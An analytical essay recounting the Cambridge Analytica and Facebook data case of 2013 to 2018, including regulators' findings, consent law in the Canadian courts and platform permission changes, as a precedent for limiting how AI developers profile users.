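# The Cambridge Analytica case as a precedent for limiting how AI developers profile users

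## The Cambridge Analytica case from 2013 to 2018

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that obtained Facebook data and personality scores on about 30 million Americans in 2014 and 2015. It got them from a company run by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, who had collected the data through a Facebook app. Fewer than 300,000 people in the United States logged in to the app. Almost everyone else was in the data only because a Facebook friend had used it. The Guardian reported the arrangement in December 2015, but it became a scandal in March 2018, when a former employee went public. The consultancy filed for bankruptcy two months later.

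Kogan's company gathered nearly all of the data in the summer and autumn of 2014 and handed over the last batch in May 2015, almost eighteen months before the 2016 US presidential election. People often date the case to 2016 because Cambridge Analytica worked for the campaigns of Donald Trump, Ted Cruz and Ben Carson in that election (Davies, 2018, *Facebook Cambridge Analytica Scandal*).

Most of what is known comes from regulators, whose findings are not equally well supported. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* sets out the facts for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Cambridge Analytica never answered the FTC's complaint, so the Commission accepted the facts as its staff had alleged them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), had more physical evidence: 31 servers, 42 laptops and computers,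 and over 300,000 documents. However, several senior figures refused to be interviewed. Kogan gave Parliament a long account of his side, but he had a reputation to defend.

### The parties

Facebook was the data holder, the company that collects data directly from users and decides who else may have it. It earned nearly all its revenue from advertising aimed at those users. Since 2007 it had also let outside developers build apps that drew on what users shared. A third party is anyone other than the user and the data holder who obtains the user's data. These developers were third parties, including Kogan's company, and so was Cambridge Analytica, which got the data through Kogan's company.

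Developers got the data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or actions from another. The data an app could get depended on its permissions, each of which covered a named kind of data, such as a birth date or the list of public pages a person had "liked". Kogan described the process to the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in *Oral evidence* (2018). An app user, meaning a person who took the survey, clicked a login button, and Facebook displayed the items the app wanted: the user's name, location and page likes, and the same items for the user's friends. These affected friends did not see this screen. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop supplying friends' data, but existing apps kept the old access for another year.

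Kogan had joined Cambridge in 2012 and ran the Cambridge Prosociality and Well-Being (CPW) Lab there. According to *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Facebook staff gave him aggregate data sets from early 2013, such as the number of friendships between people in the United States and people in the United Kingdom, and wrote papers with him. To add data on individuals, he built the CPW Lab app. *SEC v. Facebook, Inc* (2019), a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission about what Facebook had told its investors, dates the app's creation to November 2013. Between 5,000 and 15,000 people logged in to this first version for academic studies. Kogan says that none of their data went to his later client.

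The client is harder to identify because two companies acted more or less as one. SCL Elections was a British company in the SCL group, which did political and military work in many countries. Cambridge Analytica was a Delaware company formed in December 2013. Christopher Wylie, who worked for SCL in this period, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the American investor Robert Mercer held a majority of Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections held a minority. He also said that Cambridge Analytica had no staff, and that SCL employed everyone and did the work on its projects. The ICO instead called Cambridge Analytica a subsidiary of SCL, but agreed that in practice the whole group traded under the name "Cambridge Analytica".

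Alexander Nix, chief executive of Cambridge Analytica and a director of SCL Elections, signed the contract with Kogan's company on behalf of SCL Elections. Kogan told the committee that he never had a contract with Cambridge Analytica and probably first heard its name in January 2015. Phillips nevertheless found that SCL Elections had been acting for Cambridge Analytica throughout, under a services agreement that covered buying consumer data and applying psychological profiles to voters.

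### The contract of June 2014

The idea came from other Cambridge researchers, members of the university's Psychometrics Centre, who had found that they could predict personality from Facebook likes. They scored people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell American campaigns a way of choosing messages by personality. In January or February 2014, a doctoral student who consulted for SCL introduced Wylie to Kogan.

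Wylie first tried to acquire the Psychometrics Centre's existing data set. David Stillwell, who owned it, declined because he had told the participants that their data were for academic use. Stillwell, his colleague Michal Kosinski and Kogan then proposed that Kogan's app collect new data and the Centre's models turn them into scores. The Centre asked for $500,000, which SCL would not pay. Kogan tried to settle at $100,000, but the Centre refused. SCL then dropped the Centre from the project, and Kogan took on the modelling as well.

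On 29 May 2014 he incorporated Global Science Research (GSR) for the purpose, with Joseph Chancellor, a researcher from his laboratory, as an equal partner. GSR and SCL Elections signed their contract on 4 June. Under its terms GSR would:

- collect Facebook data on app users and affected friends in 11 US states;
- compute personality scores for both groups;
- match the people to voter records that SCL supplied; and
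- send the matched records back with the scores attached.

GSR kept the original data and licensed it to SCL, which paid for the collection in return. Kogan says GSR made no profit at this stage.

Kogan renamed the app the GSR App and replaced its academic terms with commercial ones, which he says Wylie supplied. The app became known by a later name, "thisisyourdigitallife". Kogan says he gave it that name in late 2014, after the collection was over, and that only a few hundred people used the app in that form. Facebook, the FTC and the ICO use the later name for the app that supplied Cambridge Analytica with data, which has caused some confusion about what people saw when they logged in.

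### The survey waves

GSR hired Qualtrics, a survey company in Utah, to recruit Americans who take surveys for money. A small trial first tested whether Facebook profiles could be matched to voter records, because a campaign would have had little use for scores it couldn't link to registered voters. The trial worked, and Qualtrics then recruited participants in four waves during the summer of 2014. Each wave had its own questions. Besides personality, they covered political orientation, enthusiasm for politics, how often people voted, whether they consistently voted for the same party, and their views on particular controversies.

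Participants received a few dollars each if they completed the survey and gave the app access to their Facebook data. Half of them at first refused to share the data, and the app then falsely promised that it would download nothing identifying. SCL covered the cost, which Phillips puts at over $500,000 including the analysis, while Kogan recalls about $800,000 in payments to Qualtrics alone.

GSR had both survey answers and likes for the app users, so it could work out which likes went with which answers. It could then use those relationships to predict the answers of affected friends, for whom it had only likes.

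According to Phillips, SCL and Cambridge Analytica also added several questions on national security for an American client, whom Phillips does not name. Emails that Wylie gave the Commons committee refer to survey work for a political action committee of John Bolton, a former US ambassador, with Arkansas, North Carolina and New Hampshire among its target states. Kogan said he knew the work was for Republicans in elections, but not for which candidates.

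The first deliveries came in the autumn of 2014, in time for the congressional elections that November. The ICO traced four batches covering about 2.1 million voters, while Kogan remembered two or three million people. SCL had commissioned campaign software for the elections from a Canadian firm, AggregateIQ, which also placed online advertisements for SCL's clients in October, some of them on Facebook.

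### The extension to all 50 states

Qualtrics had recruited participants nationwide, partly because a participant in Virginia might have friends in West Virginia. GSR therefore already held data on people outside the 11 states. In January 2015 it agreed to supply data for the remaining 39, with a smaller set of personality scores than before. This time the agreement included a fee for GSR itself, which was £200,000 according to the SEC and £230,000 according to Kogan.

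In an April 2015 addendum, GSR also agreed to hand over the Facebook data used, in the FTC's words, to "train" the algorithm behind the personality scores. For each person in the second set of data, it would also report whether they had liked any of about 500 pages that the client had chosen. With the training data, a buyer could in principle build its own scoring model and stop paying for scores. The ICO found evidence that SCL staff were discussing in 2015 how to repeat the survey work themselves.

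Kogan disputes part of this. He wrote that GSR never gave SCL the full record of likes, only those for the chosen pages, which came to about four percent of each friend's likes. A September 2015 inventory of SCL's data, which the ICO recovered, fits his account fairly well. It lists 570 data points on Facebook likes for each of 30 million people, whereas in a full record the number would vary from person to person. The inventory also lists a "Facebook social network" of 30 million people, and Kogan confirms that SCL asked for and received information on who was friends with whom.

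GSR made the final transfer in May 2015. The two sides discussed further projects, could not agree, and stopped working together.

The data also went to recipients other than SCL. In the summer of 2014, Wylie left SCL and set up his own company, Eunoia Technologies. GSR gave Eunoia its data on everyone who reported living in the United States, including all their likes, in exchange for commercial data that Kogan says never arrived. A copy without names went to Kogan's laboratory at Cambridge, and some of the predicted traits went to colleagues at the University of Toronto.

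### What the app collected

The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) gives the longest list of data fields, covering everything the app could collect if a person's privacy settings allowed it. The FTC's shorter list covers only what the parties harvested for the project.

| | From app users | From affected friends |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips: data harvested | Facebook User ID, gender, birth date, current city, friends list, page likes | Facebook User ID, name, gender, birth date, current city, page likes |
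| ICO: data the app could collect | Name, gender and other public profile data, birth date, current city, tagged photographs, page likes, timeline posts, news feed posts, friends list, email address, private messages | Name, gender and other public profile data, birth date, current city, tagged photographs, page likes |

The FTC lists names among the data collected about app users' friends, but not about the app users themselves. The SEC's complaint lists names for both groups, and Kogan told the committee that the commercial data included names, unlike his academic data. The discrepancy made little practical difference, because a Facebook User ID can be used to find a person's profile directly.

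Private messages are the most sensitive item in the table. Kogan says he collected them only for a few academic studies with the CPW Lab app. He says they came from perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 participants who had seen a consent form about the message collection, and never from friends. If so, the ICO's list probably combines permissions the app had at different times. No regulator has listed messages among the data that reached SCL.

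GSR and SCL used name, birth date and location to find the same person in a voter file. SCL could then attach the personality scores to an address, a voting history and any data it had bought from commercial brokers.

### From the first report to bankruptcy

On 11 December 2015 the Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica had built personality profiles from the Facebook data of tens of millions of people for use in American elections. Other outlets covered the political side of the story the same day. *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon* (Leswing, 2015) described a little-known data company working inside the Cruz campaign.

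A Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that day, and within days both confirmed that Kogan had passed personality scores to the company. Facebook concluded that the transfer broke its rules for developers and told both to delete what they had. Each later certified in writing that they had done so. Kogan acknowledged only in June 2016 that he had also passed on some of the underlying Facebook data. By then, his partner Chancellor had left GSR for a job at Facebook, which he started a month before the Guardian's report.

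What Cambridge Analytica did with the data in 2016 is still uncertain. Kogan said SCL had admitted to him that the Cruz campaign used the data, but he thought it unlikely that they were used for Trump. Cambridge Analytica denied using them in the presidential election. The ICO suspected that the data had played some part in that election, but could not establish from the digital evidence whether any particular campaign used any particular GSR data. It was firm that the data could not have been used in the British referendum on EU membership, because Kogan had given SCL data about American voters.

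On 16 March 2018, Facebook announced that it was suspending SCL, Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Wylie after receiving reports that not all the data had been deleted. Facebook had known about the transfer since 2015 but had not publicly acknowledged it until then. The Observer and the New York Times then published Wylie's account, which said that Cambridge Analytica had set out to use people's profiles to "target their inner demons". Facebook rejected the word "breach". In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, its deputy general counsel, Grewal (2018), argued that nobody had broken into any system and that everyone involved had given consent.

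Facebook's shares fell by almost 18 percent in ten days. Cambridge Analytica suspended Nix after undercover footage showed him boasting of bribery and entrapment, and he stopped being chief executive at the end of April. ICO investigators obtained a warrant on 23 March and searched the company's London offices that night. In May Cambridge Analytica filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code.

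### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the number of people affected range from 30 million to 87 million, mostly because they measure different things.

The number of app users is easier to establish than the number of affected friends. The FTC counts 250,000 to 270,000 app users in the United States, and the ICO counts about 300,000 or 320,000 worldwide. The FTC puts the number of affected friends at 50 to 65 million. The first press reports' figure of 50 million was an estimate that Fortune (2018) attributed to Wylie.

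The figure of 87 million people is Facebook's own upper estimate from early April 2018. Mark Zuckerberg explained on a press call, partly reproduced in AdExchanger's *Zuck Speaks*, that Facebook had no logs from when the app requested the data, so its staff had reconstructed the largest friend lists that the app's users could have had. He was confident that the true number was no higher and said it could well be lower. The total is worldwide and includes the app's users themselves. About 70.5 million of the people were in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*.

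Kogan told the committee that an app user had 200 to 300 friends on average. For 270,000 app users, that makes 54 to 81 million friends, before subtracting repeat counts of shared friends and people whose settings kept the app out. On this rough estimate, the FTC's range looks plausible and Facebook's figure looks high, though not absurd.

Cambridge Analytica received data on about 30 million people. The FTC, the SEC, the ICO and SCL's own inventory all support this figure. Headlines that said it received 87 million profiles conflated the data the app may have collected with the data GSR passed on.

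### The argument from precedent

AI developers, the companies that train AI models or run assistants built on them, also collect personal data on a large scale and let other companies connect to their services. One argument for restricting what they and their partners do with those data starts from the Cambridge Analytica case. It holds that the controls Facebook and regulators adopted or demanded for outside apps, such as narrower permissions, audits and deletion, should now apply to the profiling of AI users. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's traits or behaviour. The argument has seven premises:

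1. Kogan's app took data about people who had not agreed.
2. Narrower permissions would have prevented it.
3. A data holder can detect misuse after it has released the data.
4. Deletion can undo the misuse.
5. Data of this kind yield accurate profiles.
6. Profiles make persuasion stronger.
7. AI developers stand where outside apps stood.

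## Consent given on behalf of other people

When Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica in March 2018, its deputy general counsel argued that everyone involved had given consent. The first premise of the argument from precedent is that many of them had not. Whether they had depends on what counts as consent, and the answer may differ for people who used the app and people who only had a friend who did.

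Consent makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, as when a homeowner invites in someone who would otherwise be trespassing. *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent in Online Social Networks* (Lovato, Allard and colleagues, 2020) sets four conditions for consent: the person has accurate information and understands the agreement, nobody coerces them, they agree knowingly and intentionally, and the agreement authorises a specific course of action. The conditions are written as if the person who agrees is the person the data describe. On a social network this is often untrue, and Lovato and colleagues regard it as a more serious problem than unread terms of service. Consent to the Facebook collection therefore had to be informed, specific and given by the person concerned.

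### What app users agreed to

App users at least made their own decision to click the login button, but Phillips found that Kogan, Nix and Cambridge Analytica had used a false statement to get them to click. After half of the survey participants refused access to their Facebook data, the three added a notice to the request: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". In the notice, they also claimed to be interested only in demographics and likes. The app then collected the Facebook User ID of everyone who agreed, which was enough to identify them.

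GSR could not have kept this promise and also fulfilled its contract, which required it to match app users to individual voter records. The people who had refused were given a false reason to change their minds, on a point that a cautious person would care about. A careful participant might have noticed a contradiction, since Kogan recalled that Facebook's own login screen listed the user's name among the items requested, but that hardly makes the consent valid.

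The false statement is also the only part of the data collection for which the FTC held Cambridge Analytica liable. No count was based on the friends' lack of consent. The other two counts concerned the company's claims about Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States.

### How far one login reached

By the FTC's figures, each app user exposed the data of about 185 to 260 other people on average, counting friends shared by several users only once.

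A simple model explains how so few logins could reach so many people. Suppose that everyone on a network has d friends, and that each person installs an app with probability p, independently of everyone else. The chance that one particular friend does not install it is 1 - p. The chance that none of the d friends installs it is (1 - p)^d. The expected share of the network with at least one friend who installs the app is therefore:

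1 - (1 - p)^d

With p = 0.00135 and d = 240, the result is about 28 percent. That value of p corresponds to 270,000 app users on a network of 200 million people. 28 percent of that network is about 55 million people, which is within the FTC's range of 50 to 65 million. But the network size and the number of friends are illustrative, so the match shows only that the FTC's range is arithmetically plausible.

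| Share of the network that installs the app | Exposed, with 100 friends each | Exposed, with 240 friends each | Exposed, with 500 friends each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| 0.135% | 13% | 28% | 49% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 51% | 78% |
| 1% | 63% | 91% | 99% |

The formula does not include a person's own decision about the app. If one person in a hundred installs the app, more than nine in ten people with 240 friends are exposed, whatever they would have chosen.

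Real installation was not random, and most of what the model leaves out would lower the result. Some of the paid survey-takers probably knew each other, and the more friends app users share, the fewer distinct people they expose. Friend counts also vary, and each additional friend adds less to a person's risk than the one before, so expected exposure is lower in a network with a few very popular members than in one where everybody has the average number of friends. Some people had also closed their profiles to friends' apps. But popular people may be more likely to install apps, and an ordinary person would then have more app users among their friends than one would expect from p.

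### Facebook's defence in the Canadian courts

Facebook argued that the friends' settings had allowed the sharing. Canadian judges have examined this defence at length because the country's Privacy Commissioner took Facebook to court in February 2020 under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which governs how private organisations handle personal data.

Only about 272 people in Canada installed the app, but it obtained data on more than 600,000 Canadians. That is over 2,200 people per installer, so most of the 600,000 were presumably friends of app users in other countries. CIPPIC (2026), a legal clinic that intervened in the case, describes the 600,000 as Facebook's estimate of how many people's data it may have disclosed.

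Facebook pointed to a settings page called "Information Accessible Through Your Friends", where users could restrict the information about them that their friends' apps received. Users could also switch off the app platform, which prevented any app from accessing their non-public information. Facebook stated in its Data Policy that anyone who could see a user's information could share it with apps, and users had to accept the company's terms to open an account.

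This defence has some merit. People repeat what their friends tell them all the time, and it would be absurd to require them to ask permission every time. Facebook's settings even let users block such sharing, which they can't do with ordinary gossip.

In 2023 the Federal Court dismissed the Commissioner's case. The judge complained of an "evidentiary vacuum" because the Commissioner had called no users to describe what they expected and no experts to explain what Facebook could have done differently. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 9 September 2024. Rennie (2024), in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc*, wrote for a unanimous panel that such evidence was unnecessary. Under PIPEDA, consent is valid only if a reasonable person would understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to, however hard the company tried to explain them.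 The reasonable person is a legal standard that judges construct, so no witness can testify to what that person thinks.

Rennie also faulted the lower court for treating app users and their friends as one group. App users could see which kinds of data an app wanted and follow a link to its privacy policy. Their friends could do neither, because they did not know anyone was using the app. When they joined Facebook, they had in effect accepted "an unknown disclosure, to an unknown app, at an unknown time", for an unknown purpose.

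A friend of an app's user who read every word of Facebook's Data Policy would have had good reason to think that it ruled out a sale of their data to a political consultancy. The policy illustrated the sharing of friends' information with harmless cases, such as a music app that shows people what their friends are listening to. It also assured readers that an app could use a friend's information "only in connection with the person that gave the permission".

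The court found that app users had not given meaningful consent either, without relying on the false promise that the FTC had found. Rennie asked whether a reasonable person who downloads a personality quiz would understand that they were accepting the risk that the app would take their data and their friends' data, against Facebook's own rules, and sell them for political targeting. Facebook's Terms of Service ran to about 4,500 words and its Data Policy to about 9,100, and Mark Zuckerberg had told the US Senate that most people probably did not read them in full. Users could not negotiate the terms. Many of the privacy settings also allowed disclosure by default, and Rennie held that leaving a default alone is not a choice. This last point weakens the argument based on privacy settings most, because settings give little protection to people who do not know there is anything to refuse.

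Facebook also argued that the regulator had approved its approach. In an investigation in 2008 and 2009, the Commissioner's office had recommended that Facebook stop disclosing the data of people who had not themselves added an app. The office dropped this recommendation after Facebook proposed a new permission screen for app users, partly because it accepted that many apps were social by nature. In 2010 it told Facebook that the company had met its commitments. Rennie held that this did not excuse Facebook, because the office had qualified its approval and urged further improvement. Still, the office had identified the problem with friends' data about five years before Kogan's company used such data, and had settled for better consent from app users.

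The ruling is not final. The Federal Court of Appeal suspended its order in December 2024, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in June 2025 to hear Facebook's appeal. The judges heard the case on 19 March 2026 and reserved their decision (Supreme Court of Canada docket, *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*). At the hearing, they repeatedly asked Facebook's lawyer whether the company's policies had allowed meaningful consent (Swift, 2026, *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court*).

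The court had apparently still not ruled in late October, when the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026) pointed to a tension in the Commissioner's position. In new guidance on children, the Commissioner recognises that meaningful consent depends on an individual's capacity, but his office has relied on a single objective standard when arguing the Facebook case. The two positions can perhaps be reconciled, since Rennie listed the demographics of a service's users among the things a court should consider.

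The dispute is over whether Facebook's general terms and settings are legally enough for consent. Nobody claims that the friends received a request from the app and accepted it. So even if Facebook wins, the friends did not agree in that ordinary sense, and the first premise is true of them.

### Consent that depends on other people's settings

Better settings are one possible repair. Lovato and colleagues propose "distributed consent", in which a user shares data only with contacts who have also protected themselves. They tested the idea in simulations on the friendship networks of American colleges and universities, recorded on Facebook in September 2005. Each simulated user had one of three settings:

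- At level 0, users share with all their friends, and an outside party such as an app can observe them directly.
- At level 1, they still share with all their friends, but the outside party cannot observe them directly.
- At level 2, which is distributed consent, they share only with friends at level 1 or 2.

The simulation left two thirds of users at level 0, assuming that only a third of people care enough about privacy to change a default. The outside party directly observed a small share of the level 0 accounts. Through them it observed everyone whose data reached those accounts, and then everyone whose data reached that second group. It therefore reached further than Kogan's app, which stopped at direct friends.

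An observer that began with 1 percent of the level 0 accounts could observe 90 to 100 percent of the population under existing settings. A few adopters of distributed consent made little difference, but observation started to fall sharply once roughly one user in five had adopted it. With a third of all users at level 2, close to half of all accounts escaped observation, including some belonging to people who had not adopted distributed consent but whose friends had. The same level of adoption halved the number of people observed by a weaker observer, which began with 0.05 percent of the level 0 accounts and reached about half the population.

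In the simulations, a third of users care about privacy, and the best results require all of them to choose the new setting. The simulations also assume that people's privacy settings are unrelated to how many friends they have. Distributed consent would have protected everyone who adopted it from an app like Kogan's, but so would Facebook's existing switch for turning off the app platform. Both depend on people changing a default, which was also a problem for Facebook's defence.

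The results were worse when the same people used two platforms and the observer could follow them across both. Lovato and colleagues added a "consent passport", which carries a user's settings across platforms. No large protected group appeared when half of the distributed-consent users had one, and the benefits became substantial only when about 90 percent did.

### Other people's data in AI services

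AI services give people more ways to hand over other people's data. The best evidence comes from *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, for which Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) asked 465 people in the United States to install an app that requested their contacts, calendar, location and photos. The app sent a selection of this data, including no more than ten photos per person, to freely available AI models with instructions to infer sensitive facts. Each participant then rated five inferences. Participants judged 48.8 percent of them accurate and another 16.7 percent somewhat accurate.

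Many of the inferences extended beyond the phone's owner. In the researchers' overlapping categories, 23.9 percent concerned the user "or someone close to them", 9.6 percent a family member or relationship, and 2.2 percent a child. One participant confirmed an inference that they or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. Another was uncomfortable with an inference about addiction recovery, because people they knew in recovery might not want others to find out.

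Radway and colleagues built the system to look for sensitive facts and show the most striking ones, so an ordinary assistant would probably produce fewer. But even this careful study, which had an ethics review, could not avoid having participants give permission and judge the results on behalf of relatives and friends who had no part in it.

After seeing the inferences, participants felt less comfortable sharing each kind of data, especially photos, and 52 percent said they would change how they grant permissions. Their earlier consent had evidently been less informed than it seemed. Radway and colleagues recommend that when an app requests data, phones tell people what the app might infer as well as why it wants access, and that phones record which individual photos an app opens. These measures would improve the phone owner's consent but would not obtain anyone else's. They also recommend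 that companies supplying AI models ban the use of those models for invasive inferences, a measure that would not depend on anyone's consent. Radway and colleagues describe the ban as protecting users, but it would also have to cover the people around them.

Access to a mailbox shows the difficulty more clearly. Suppose a user sets up a connector, a link that lets an AI assistant read from or act in another service, so that the assistant can sort and answer email. The messages come from hundreds of people and discuss many more. Strictly, the AI developer would need consent from all of them, but it cannot know who they are until the assistant has read the messages. Contacting them afterwards would reveal private correspondence to them and perhaps to others.

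The exposure formula applies here too. If 1 percent of mailbox owners connect an assistant, a person with 240 correspondents has about a 91 percent chance that at least one of them has. Ordinary email has no setting that lets this person keep a correspondent's assistant from reading their messages. A provider could offer one among its own customers, but messages also pass between providers, so wider protection would need the kind of coordination that Lovato and colleagues found hard to achieve on just two platforms.

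The hardest case to regulate is also the most ordinary one, in which someone pastes a friend's messages into a chatbot and asks whether the friend is angry. People have always shown letters to someone they trust, and few would say that the writer must agree first. PIPEDA allows for this because it accepts implied consent for less sensitive information, and a person who sends an ordinary message can expect the recipient to seek help in answering it. But the sender would not expect an AI developer to train a model on the message, or to store their troubles in the assistant's memory, which keeps facts for later conversations. If the message concerns an illness, even pasting it into the chatbot is doubtful, because PIPEDA generally calls for express consent to use sensitive information. The developer has no practical way to get that consent from someone it never deals with.

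Requiring consent from everyone in these cases would be unworkable, because it would make assistants useless for most correspondence. Treating the user's click as consent for everyone would repeat the arrangement that Rennie rejected. A narrower rule looks more practical, under which the user's consent would let the developer use other people's information only to carry out that user's request. The developer could not profile the friend, train on the messages or pass them to a partner, even if the user had agreed to it. The friend would still not have consented, but the developer could do much less with their information. Facebook's Data Policy came close to such a rule when it gave an assurance that apps would use friends' information only in connection with the person who gave permission. But Facebook's app permissions controlled only which data apps received, and a contract governed what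 apps did with it.

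## Permissions and limits on purpose

The second premise is that narrower permissions would have prevented the misuse of Facebook data. Facebook's permissions in 2014 were broad, and one change to them would have kept almost all the affected friends out of Kogan's data. But a permission controls only what leaves the data holder's servers, not what a developer does with its copy. GSR scored its copy, matched it to voter records and passed it to SCL without needing Facebook's help.

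### How an app obtains data

On Facebook, as on most services that admit outside apps, an app obtains data in five steps:

1. The user clicks a login button in the app and arrives at a page run by the data holder.
2. The data holder shows a permission screen, which lists the kinds of data the app wants.
3. If the user agrees, the data holder issues an access token, a string of characters that represents this user's grant to this app. The app does not receive the user's password.
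4. The app sends the token with a request through the API, for instance for the user's page likes. The data holder's software checks whether the token covers those data and returns either the data or an error.
5. The developer stores the response on its own server.

Most services, including Google's, manage such grants through a standard called OAuth, according to Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*.

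A data holder can refuse a developer's request, return fewer fields or cancel the access token, but it loses technical control of the data once they reach the developer's server. Cancelling the token then only stops new requests. The developer can still copy the stored data or combine them with other records without making another request.

### Which data, for what purpose and for whom

Facebook's Platform Policy of November 2013, when Kogan created his app, limited which data developers could get, what they could use the data for, and to whom they could pass them on. Developers could request only the data they needed to operate their app, and could use friends' data only as part of the user's experience in the app. They could not sell data. They also could not transfer data, including anonymous or derived data, to an advertising network or data broker, even if the user agreed. The Office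 of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc. by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2019) reproduces these terms.

Facebook's software enforced only the limit on which data an app could collect, and only in part. The API returned only data that the user's permission covered, but until 2014 no one at Facebook routinely checked whether an app needed the data it asked for. The limits on using the data and passing it to others existed only in the contract.

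The rule about use is a form of purpose limitation, which forbids collecting data for one stated purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. Kogan's app broke this rule in a way the API could not detect, because a request for a person's page likes looks the same whether the developer is studying well-being or scoring voters. He had registered the app for academic studies. An undated screenshot that he later gave Facebook, apparently from that period, shows a promise to participants that their data would be used only for research and would never go to companies. In the summer of 2014 he turned the app into a commercial one, and it kept its access to friends' data. On 26 July he deleted the statement in the app's Facebook description that it would not use data commercially, and the app went on receiving data.

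Facebook acknowledged to the Canadian investigators that the app had broken the policy. The app had apparently requested data it did not need, used friends' data for purposes outside the app, and sold and transferred data derived from users' information.

A data holder can sometimes keep the records and release only results, so that it limits what data it shares instead of relying on a rule about how the data is used. Facebook did this in 2013 when it gave Kogan aggregate data sets, since nobody can look up an individual voter in a count of friendships between two countries. A music app could likewise receive a list of bands popular among a user's friends, without the friends' names. This works for uses that the data holder has foreseen and is willing to build tools for, but some apps need the records themselves, such as one that sorts a user's own photographs.

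### The grace period

Version 1 of the Graph API, Facebook's main channel for outside apps, let an app ask its users for data about their friends. On 30 April 2014, Facebook announced version 2, which removed those permissions for most apps. Spehar (2014) wrote in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0* that people had told the company they were "often surprised when a friend shares their information with an app". App Developer Magazine explained that under version 2, a request for a user's friends returned only those who also used the app. Users could also decline individual permissions instead of having to accept them all.

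New apps had to use version 2 immediately, but existing apps had until 30 April 2015 to switch. Kogan's app therefore kept its access to friends' data throughout the survey waves. Phillips found that this made Kogan an appealing partner for Cambridge Analytica and SCL, because a new app built for the project in June 2014 could not have collected friends' data.

Without the grace period, GSR could have collected data only on the Americans who logged in to the app, less than one percent of the number of people in SCL's inventory. So the second premise is right about their friends, who accounted for nearly all of the data, but not about the app users, whose data GSR could still have misused.

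Version 2 also gave new users of an app an identification number specific to that app, so that two developers could not easily combine their records. This change would have made less difference, because GSR could match people to voter files by name, birth date and location without Facebook's general user number.

Developers needed time to rewrite working apps, which is an ordinary reason for the grace period. Facebook could have withdrawn friends' data at once and allowed a year for the other changes, but this would have broken apps that used the data legitimately. Version 2 did not end access to friends' data for everyone. Facebook told the Canadian investigators that it still approved various kinds of access outside the new rules for some companies, including Netflix, Microsoft, Spotify and the Royal Bank of Canada. Apps that needed friends' data to operate, and those that built Facebook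 into a phone or games console, could also apply for an exception.

### What Facebook's reviewers decided

Version 2 came with a review process, first called Login Review and later App Review. An app that wanted more than a user's public profile, email address and friend list had to get Facebook's approval before asking the user for it.

Kogan applied on 6 May 2014, a week after the announcement. He wanted to keep the data his app already received about its users and add much more, including their religious and political views, relationship status, news feed and messages. He described the app as a research tool for psychologists who wanted to link personality traits with behaviour on Facebook. Facebook refused the next day, because the app was "not using the data gained from this permission to enhance the in-app experience".

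The refusal had no effect on the running app. It came four weeks before GSR signed its contract with SCL, and for the following year the app continued to receive birth dates, cities and likes that Facebook had decided the app did not need. Facebook told the investigators that its reviewers had considered how the app would operate under version 2, not how it was operating under version 1. It also argued that the reviewers assessed requests for permissions and did not check compliance with the Platform Policy.

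The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada did not accept this explanation. Kogan's own description showed that he was using friends' data for research, but Facebook's policy allowed apps to use that data only within the user's experience of the app. Facebook also never read the app's privacy policy, and the app had failed at least twice to provide a working link to it. The Office concluded that a proper review would have let Facebook cut off the app's access 11 months before version 2 took effect for existing apps.

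Disabling the app would have been a strong remedy at that point, because any replacement would have been a new app, subject to version 2. But Facebook seems at least as likely to have issued a warning, because a reviewer in early May would have found an academic project that broke the rules, run by a psychologist who was working with Facebook's own researchers.

App Review reduced what apps generally asked for. In November 2014 Facebook (2014) reported that the average app requested two permissions, down from five. Between April 2014 and April 2018 Facebook received 590,827 requests, rejected 51 percent of them in full and another 5 percent in part, and approved the rest. Not all of these rejections were about privacy, since Facebook's advice to developers also listed broken login buttons and incorrect branding as common reasons.

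Users would have screened requests much less strictly. According to *What to Expect on April 30* (Cross, 2015), people approved commonly requested permissions, such as email address and birthday, more than 97 percent of the time. In The Atlantic's *My Cow Game Extracted Your Facebook Data*, a game developer recalls that Facebook left such decisions to users for years before 2014. Even careful users might not have known what an app received by default.

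### The restrictions of 2018

After the scandal broke in March 2018, Facebook (2018) paused app review and announced that apps would need approval to request friend lists. In April its chief technology officer, Schroepfer, announced nine more changes in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*. More followed in July, as Engadget reported. The table sets out how each change would have affected Kogan's data collection if Facebook had introduced it by spring 2014 and applied it to existing apps.

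| Restriction in 2018 | Likely effect on the collection in 2014 |
|---|---|
| March: approval needed for friend lists | Could have denied GSR the record of who was friends with whom |
| April: stricter approval for likes, photos, posts and similar data | Could have stopped the project, because GSR needed app users' likes to build its model |
| April: no access to religious or political views, relationship status, education, reading or listening | Little, because Facebook had refused Kogan these data in May 2014 |
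| April: access ends if a person appears not to have used the app for three months | Little, because a paid survey needs each participant only once |
| April: less access to events, groups and pages, and closure of an old Instagram API | None, because no regulator lists such data among those the app collected |
| April: no search for people by phone number or email address | None, because this closed a separate route for copying public profiles |
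| April: shorter storage of Android call and text records | None, because these were records that Facebook itself collected |
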